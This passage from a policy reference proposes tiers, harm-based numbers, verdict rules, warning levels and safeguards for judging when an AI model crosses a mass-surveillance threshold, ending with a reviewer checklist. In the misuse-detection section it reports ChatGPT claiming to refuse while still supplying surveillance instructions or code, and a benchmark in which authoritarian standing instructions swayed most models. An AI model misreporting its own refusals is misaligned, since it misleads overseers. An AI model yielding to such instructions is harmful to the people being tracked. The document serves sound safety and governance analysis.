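Anterola and colleagues applied a similar calculation to companies' cyber thresholds. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of their other inputs were their own assumptions. When they tried the method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. Surveillance would probably have the same problem today, since there is no comparable estimate of how much political imprisonment it causes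 each year.

Expected harm is therefore better for checking a surveillance threshold than for setting one. To calculate it, a developer must write down assumptions about who would use the model and how often, and critics can then challenge each assumption separately.

### Lessons for surveillance tests

Cyber evaluators learned to treat tests of single skills and tests of whole operations as different kinds of evidence. Individual challenges show which skills have improved, and a cyber range tests whether the model can combine them in a full operation. The nearest surveillance equivalent to a range would be to have the model work through every stage of an operation on the fictional population from the comparison study. High scores on profiling and account matching are a good reason to run that test, but they can't replace it.

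The tests should also include targets that resist. OpenAI's cyber range has no defenders trying to stop the model, and most privacy tests use people who aren't trying to hide. The cyber tiers do at least separate "reasonably hardened" targets from "hardened" ones. This difference in resistance is another reason to report results for frequent writers and careful writers separately.

OpenAI's rule of acting when it can't rule out that a model has reached a tier also suits surveillance, because definitive evidence may require a full operation against real people. A developer could set a minimum score for each stage and apply safeguards once a model reaches all of them. But a model that misses one minimum isn't always safe. A state that requires platforms to record real names doesn't need a model to identify people, so a model that is poor at identification could still provide every capability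 the state lacks. The minimum scores should therefore cover only the stages that the actor in the scenario can't manage without the model.

A simple trigger can be stricter or looser than it looks. Anterola and colleagues propose that cyber safeguards should start when a model completes AISI's range at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the budget fixed in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky result, they require the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would therefore trigger safeguards in about 10% of evaluations with ten attempts and 63% of those with a hundred. One success may be a sensible trigger for a very dangerous ability, but the developer should know that this is the rule it is choosing.

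Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench as a measure of cyber risk because models already solve about 93% of it. AISI's ranges lasted only a little longer. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models have saturated AISI's test environment, so it can no longer measure further improvement well. OpenAI added scenarios to its own range in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026.

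Scores on some privacy tests, such as matching people to their Netflix history from eight film ratings, are already near the maximum. Evaluators can make such a test harder by giving the model less information. They should run the old and new versions together on at least one model to tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from 8 July doesn't commit to decisive tests in advance. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

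This is realistic, given how quickly the cyber tests stopped being useful. But it makes the threshold harder to enforce, because a company that chooses the tests after seeing the model can choose ones that favour a release. Independent reviewers could reduce this problem, as Anthropic suggests. For surveillance, a developer could also set the scenario and the definition of a tracked person in advance, even if it later has to replace the test.

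### Where the comparison fails

Cyberattackers can usually tell when they have gained access to a system and can keep trying until they do, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to count one success in 16 attempts as a pass. But a security service that asks a model 16 times who owns an account may get several names and have no way to tell which is right. A surveillance test should therefore score the one answer the service would act on, whether it is right or wrong.

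Surveillance also has no last step, whereas an attack on AISI's cyber range is clearly complete when the model takes over the network. A person's record can go out of date the day after a test ends, so the result depends on the test period the evaluators choose.

Defenders can often repair the weakness that a cyberattack uses, and a single repair can protect everyone who installs it. When Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Privacy attacks are harder to defend against this way, because people can't withdraw posts that someone has already copied, and a change of name or address doesn't remove the clues in their old writing. A platform can restrict bulk collection, but this protects people only from actors that haven't yet collected the data.

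This also makes it harder to give defenders special access. In cybersecurity, OpenAI can let vetted specialists use a powerful model to find flaws before criminals do. An opposition group might use a model to check whether its members' anonymous accounts reveal who they are. But its request would look much like a police request, since both would supply someone's posts and ask who wrote them.

The law is also a less useful dividing line for surveillance than for cyber operations. OpenAI trains its models to refuse unauthorised destructive actions on other people's systems, and checking for the owner's permission is a workable way to decide what is authorised. People under surveillance rarely give permission, and official authorisation can't take its place in scenarios where the government is doing the surveillance.

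Cyber incidents are also easier to count than cases of surveillance, although the counts are incomplete. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. The worldwide estimate of $500 billion is about 30 times as large, partly because the FBI counts only reported losses. Victims of cyber incidents often notice that their money is gone or their systems have stopped working. People under surveillance may never find out, and the state that holds the records has strong reasons to keep them secret.

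A surveillance threshold may be harder to check after a release than a cyber threshold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. The benchmarks may have exaggerated the danger, safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed more time. A cyber catastrophe would have been hard to miss, but if a model had helped a government identify thousands of its critics, there might have been no visible sign of it in the months after release.

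## Writing the threshold and judging whether a model has reached it

No published framework or proposal appears to set a numerical threshold for surveillance capability, so a developer that wanted one would have to write its own. Recent proposals for US law would not help. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk as California does, by death, injury and damage. Playtech's *Anthropic vrea ca guvernul SUA să poată opri un AI*, a Romanian news report from October, describes a draft law that Anthropic discussed with US legislators. The law would let a court suspend a model only over biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, so it would not cover a model that helped a government track its whole opposition.

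In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a scenario in which AI gives a small group enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They list mass surveillance as one route to it. Their definition is useful for deciding what the worst tier of a surveillance threshold should cover, but it contains no quantities.

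### Three illustrative tiers

The tiers below are this reference's own illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted them.

| Tier | What changes | Defining quantity | Illustrative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheaper surveillance | A state that can already track its critics does it for far less | Cost per tracked person, with coverage no lower than before | A tenth or less of the cost with 2021 tools |
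| 2. New actors | A weak state or private group can do what only rich states could | Coverage of the target group within that actor's budget | At least 50% for no more than $500 a person, where 2021 tools would give less than 25% |
| 3. Whole population | A state keeps a current record on most of its people | Share of all adults with a current record | At least 75%, rechecked every month, for no more than $10 a person per year |

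These thresholds resemble what the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based thresholds, for which a developer names an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that lead to it, then tests whether a model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

Tier 1 uses Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule. A model that cut the cost of tracking 10,000 people from $12.5 million to $2.5 million would not reach the threshold, because that is only a fivefold reduction. Tier 1 is the least severe tier because the state could already do the tracking, but the savings might pay for an operation against another group.

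The invented country belongs in tier 2 because, by assumption, older tools would let its security service track only 20% of the protest organisers on the same budget. A private group would need a separate limit, perhaps 500 people, because it can do serious harm with far fewer names than a state would want.

Tier 3 has no target group because a state with current records on everyone can decide later whom to target. In the invented country, 75% of adults is 37.5 million people. Watching them would cost $3.75 billion a year at the assumed $100 per person, more than the $2.8 billion estimated for the wages of a secret police force at the Stasi's staffing ratio. At $10 per person, it would cost $375 million. The state would also need data beyond public posts, because only 80% of adults have usable text and it would have to succeed with 94% of that group to reach 75% of all adults. Someone who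 started from Stead and Hobbs's "majority" could defend a level just above 50% instead of 75%.

### Choosing the numbers

A capability threshold should follow from a decision about how much harm is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a developer first set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. The developer then builds a risk model that connects capabilities to harm, and looks for the capability at which the harm would exceed the limit.

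For tier 2, suppose one government a year attempts an operation like the one in the invented country, whether or not it has the model. If it imprisons one in five tracked people for five years, each tracked person adds one person-year of lost liberty on average. Older tools would already let it track 10,000 people, so the harm from the model includes only people tracked beyond that number. The table leaves out anyone imprisoned by mistake.

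| Extra person-years accepted per year | Governments that try each year | People tracked at the limit | Coverage threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 25,000 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 2 | 17,500 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 30% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 14,000 | 28% |

On these assumptions, a developer that chose 50% would accept 15,000 extra person-years of political imprisonment each year. If a year in prison is half as bad as a year lost to death, this equals about 188 deaths. To match the 50 deaths in California's law, the threshold would have to be 28%, which the invented service almost reaches already. This suggests that 50% is lenient, although the comparison is rough because California's law counts deaths from a single incident and the table gives a yearly expectation.

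The number of governments matters as much as the model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for asking mostly whether a capability could cause great harm and paying little attention to how likely that harm is.

Koessler and colleagues found three ways in which regulators decide what risk is acceptable: looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Copying is common but gives inconsistent answers. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability per year ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. No industry has an accepted rate of political imprisonment to copy, so someone has to judge directly what rate is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. They also advise that risk thresholds should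 only inform decisions for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

A single allowance also has to cover all the tiers together. US regulators of rocket launches once permitted a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that accepted 15,000 person-years for each of three surveillance tiers would be accepting 45,000 in total.

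The EU Code of Practice lets developers choose what level of risk they accept. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must define in advance measurable tiers based on capabilities, so that they can't change that level just before a release.

### Three verdicts

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold, and developers have handled this in at least three ways. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, and that Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower chemical and biological threshold. OpenAI later presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out the Critical tier.

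A surveillance policy should set out these possibilities beforehand. Anterola and colleagues' cyber rule, which uses the lower end of a confidence interval, works here if the cutoff rises from zero to 50%. The third column applies if evaluators run the whole operation on 100 volunteers and use an exact 95% interval.

| Verdict | Evidence for tier 2 | Volunteers tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The whole range for coverage is at or above 50%, the cost is within the limit, and 2021 tools do much worse | 61 or more |
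| Ruled out | The whole range for coverage is below 50%, or the cost would stay above the limit after any plausible price fall | 39 or fewer |
| Undetermined | Anything else | 40 to 60 |

The evaluator must show that every condition holds to conclude that a model has reached the threshold, but can rule this out by showing that one condition fails. One failed stage can be enough, for example when too few targets post anything online, but only if the actor cannot work around that stage.

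Tests on easy targets raise the model's score, so they are also better for showing that it hasn't reached a threshold than for showing that it has. If the model tracks only 30 of 100 volunteers, it would probably do worse against real dissidents, provided that the evaluators used a version that doesn't refuse, gave it good tools and supplied all the data the actor would have. If it tracks 70, they have to correct for the easier conditions before concluding that it has reached the threshold.

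A result of "undetermined" must have consequences, or a developer could avoid safeguards by running small tests. Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as one between false alarms and misses. When safeguards such as extra monitoring of bulk requests impose little burden, it makes sense to risk a false alarm. A reasonable rule would treat the threshold as reached if the central estimate is at or above it. If the estimate is lower, the developer would have a fixed time to run a better test, with basic monitoring in place until then.

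### The verdict on the invented country

The service tracks an estimated 27.7% of the protest organisers at $325 each, which is within the cost limit but below the 50% mark. It could still meet the threshold, because coverage could be as high as 55% if the stage rates are shares of the whole target group. Published results seldom make clear whether they are, so the verdict is undetermined.

Better evidence could change this judgment even if the model stayed the same. If the evaluator confirmed that the rates apply to people who had passed the earlier stages, coverage would be between 16% and 44%, even after allowing for errors in every rate. The evaluator could then rule out, on these assumptions, that the model has reached the threshold.

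A better model could also change the result. If screening found 90% of the targets with usable text instead of 70%, and identification succeeded for 80% of those flagged instead of 55%, coverage would rise to 51.8%. The service would track 25,920 people at about $231 each, and the central estimate would cross the threshold. So narrow a crossing would be hard to confirm, because evaluators would need around 2,800 volunteers for an even chance that the whole confidence interval would lie above 50%. The rule about central estimates is useful in such cases because the developer would have to act without waiting for that test.

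### A warning level and repeat tests

A developer needs time to build safeguards, so it should set a warning level below the threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that, in a government-led AI project, the duty to report a capability should begin before the risk becomes unacceptable.

The gap should be at least as large as any plausible rise in coverage between two tests. In the invented country, the two improvements together add 24 percentage points. A single new model can bring a gain of that size, as happened on OpenAI's own cyber range. A warning level of 25% coverage would therefore be sensible, and the service has already passed it. The developer would now have to tell its regulator, prepare the tier 2 safeguards and run the whole-chain test.

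In the policies that METR compared, developers typically test before release, during training and after release. For surveillance, the later tests shouldn't depend on the calendar alone. The developer should repeat the assessment in any of these cases:

- It releases a new or updated model, including a small, cheap one.
- Someone publishes a better way to combine models or connect them to search tools.
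- The actor in the scenario gains an important source of data, such as a real-name register.
- The price of the model's work falls below a level fixed in advance.
- Six months have passed since the last test.

The developer can calculate the price trigger when it runs the first test. Suppose the better model costs $0.59 per account for screening instead of one cent. Coverage would still be 51.8%, but the cost per tracked person would be about $1,126, above the limit. The service would meet the limit once screening fell to about 18 cents per account. At the published rates of price decline, this could take from five months to more than two years. If the developer records the 18-cent trigger, anyone can check it against a price list to see when the verdict needs review.

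### Responses to a crossing

Four responses are available to a developer whose model reaches a tier, and they work less well when the customer is a government.

| Response | Private customer | Government customer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse detection | Works on the developer's own service | Works only if the government lets the developer see how it uses the model |
| Customer checks | Can exclude people with no legitimate need | Proof of identity is easy to supply, so the developer has to judge conduct |
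| Contract limits | The developer can close the account | Depends on the government's consent, and on a way to check |
| Disclosure | Warns the public and other developers | The developer can publish its verdict on the model, but the use may stay secret |

Misuse detection looks for patterns such as one customer submitting thousands of strangers' posts. It can't rely on the model's objections, because Hussain found that ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing but still supplied detailed surveillance instructions or working code. A customer who writes the model's standing instructions has even more influence over its behavior. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, found that a simple authoritarian standing instruction greatly increased those tendencies and only two of 17 models were robust to it. The benchmark did not test tracking, but its result supports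 keeping the detection system separate from the model.

Customer checks determine who gets access to a capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that current frameworks specify what developers must do as capability rises but say little about who may obtain it. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same model can be unacceptable with public weights yet acceptable with vetted access. They want auditors to measure how often false customers pass the checks, how often users evade monitoring and how easily someone could buy access through a third party. Customer checks no longer help once the weights are public, and disclosure is then the only one of the four responses left.

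Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is the main evidence on contract limits. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the company's share prospectus states that the department suggested it could use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. A contract can therefore keep one developer's model out of an operation without preventing the operation.

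Disclosure about government customers is also limited. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). But a verdict on a model describes the developer's own product and reveals nothing about a contract. An outside check would make the verdict more credible, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standardised external audits of frontier frameworks exist.

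With a government customer, the most reliable measures are those the developer completes before delivery. It can publish the verdict, decline to sell, or supply a version that can't process accounts in bulk. The developer can more easily refuse a foreign government than its own, which can retaliate. Measures that operate after delivery need the government's cooperation. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes that military AI should require several independent authorisations for extreme actions. A surveillance system might similarly require approval from both a court and a second agency before screening a whole population. This could work in a country with independent courts, but would add little protection where the ruler controls them.

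### Three objections

A threshold can seem to permit everything below it. A government that tracked all 500 members of a small religious group would be far below a threshold of 25,000 people. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds tend to reflect general welfare more than individual liberties. A joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, made the related complaint that a draft of the EU Code of Practice included fundamental rights only for information. A threshold therefore can't be the only rule. Usage policies and privacy law have to cover smaller operations, and a developer can also set stricter limits for groups at particular risk, just as US oil and gas facilities must set stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Even with these protections, a company might cite a "ruled out" verdict as proof that its model is harmless.

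Publishing a threshold might also help repressive states. The wording of the threshold reveals little, since a security service already knows that it wants to find people cheaply. A verdict of "reached" is more useful to it, because it identifies a model worth buying or stealing. Detailed results would help most, since they show which stage is weakest and which tools improve it. A developer can publish the threshold, the verdict and the range, and give the rest only to reviewers. Withholding details achieves less once a model's weights are public, so the developer should settle the verdict before releasing the weights.

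The third objection is that lawful investigators need the same ability. A detective who identifies one anonymous blackmailer uses the same skill as a secret police force that searches 40 million accounts, but on a far smaller scale, so a limit on volume would not affect most investigations. Volume would not separate every lawful investigation from secret policing, though. ICE planned to give contractors batches of 50,000 people a month to locate, twice the number in the tier 2 example, and tax authorities search for fraud across whole populations. The tier 2 example differs because the service selects people for protesting, which a developer may be unable to see. Koessler and colleagues suggest that duties on developers are most justified when nobody further down the supply chain could be held responsible. Working courts can hold a police force responsible, so the case for restricting the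 developer is strongest for customers whom no court will restrain. A policy that treats all police forces alike will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

### A checklist for reviewers

Existing frameworks give reviewers little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores are based only on the written frameworks and don't measure what companies do in practice.

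A reviewer of someone else's surveillance assessment could ask:

1. Did the developer fix the actor, data, target group, population, coverage, period and cost before it tested the model?
2. Could two people who agreed on every measurement still disagree about the verdict? If so, which word in the threshold is responsible?
3. How much harm does the chosen number accept, and who decided that this was acceptable?
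4. Did the evaluators run the older tools on current data, with analysts who knew how to use them?
5. For each stage, what is the rate a percentage of? If the evaluators multiplied rates from different groups of people, did they also give the upper and lower bounds?
6. Were the test subjects trying to hide, and how much had they written?
7. Did the test include enough people outside the target group to support the claimed false positive rate?
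8. Did the evaluators use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and did they report its tools and computing budget?
9. Does the cost include staff, second looks and the watching of people flagged by mistake? What is the date of the prices?
10. How many people would the operation wrongly flag or wrongly name?
11. Is the verdict "reached", "ruled out" or "undetermined", and does the whole range support it?
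12. What are the warning level, the price trigger and the date of the next test?
13. For each safeguard, what result would show that it works well enough, and has anyone tested it against the actor in the scenario, including a government?
14. Did different people assess the separate stages? Koessler and colleagues suggest this because assessors who can't see the final result have less opportunity to steer it.
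15. Has the developer changed the threshold since the last version, and did it explain why?
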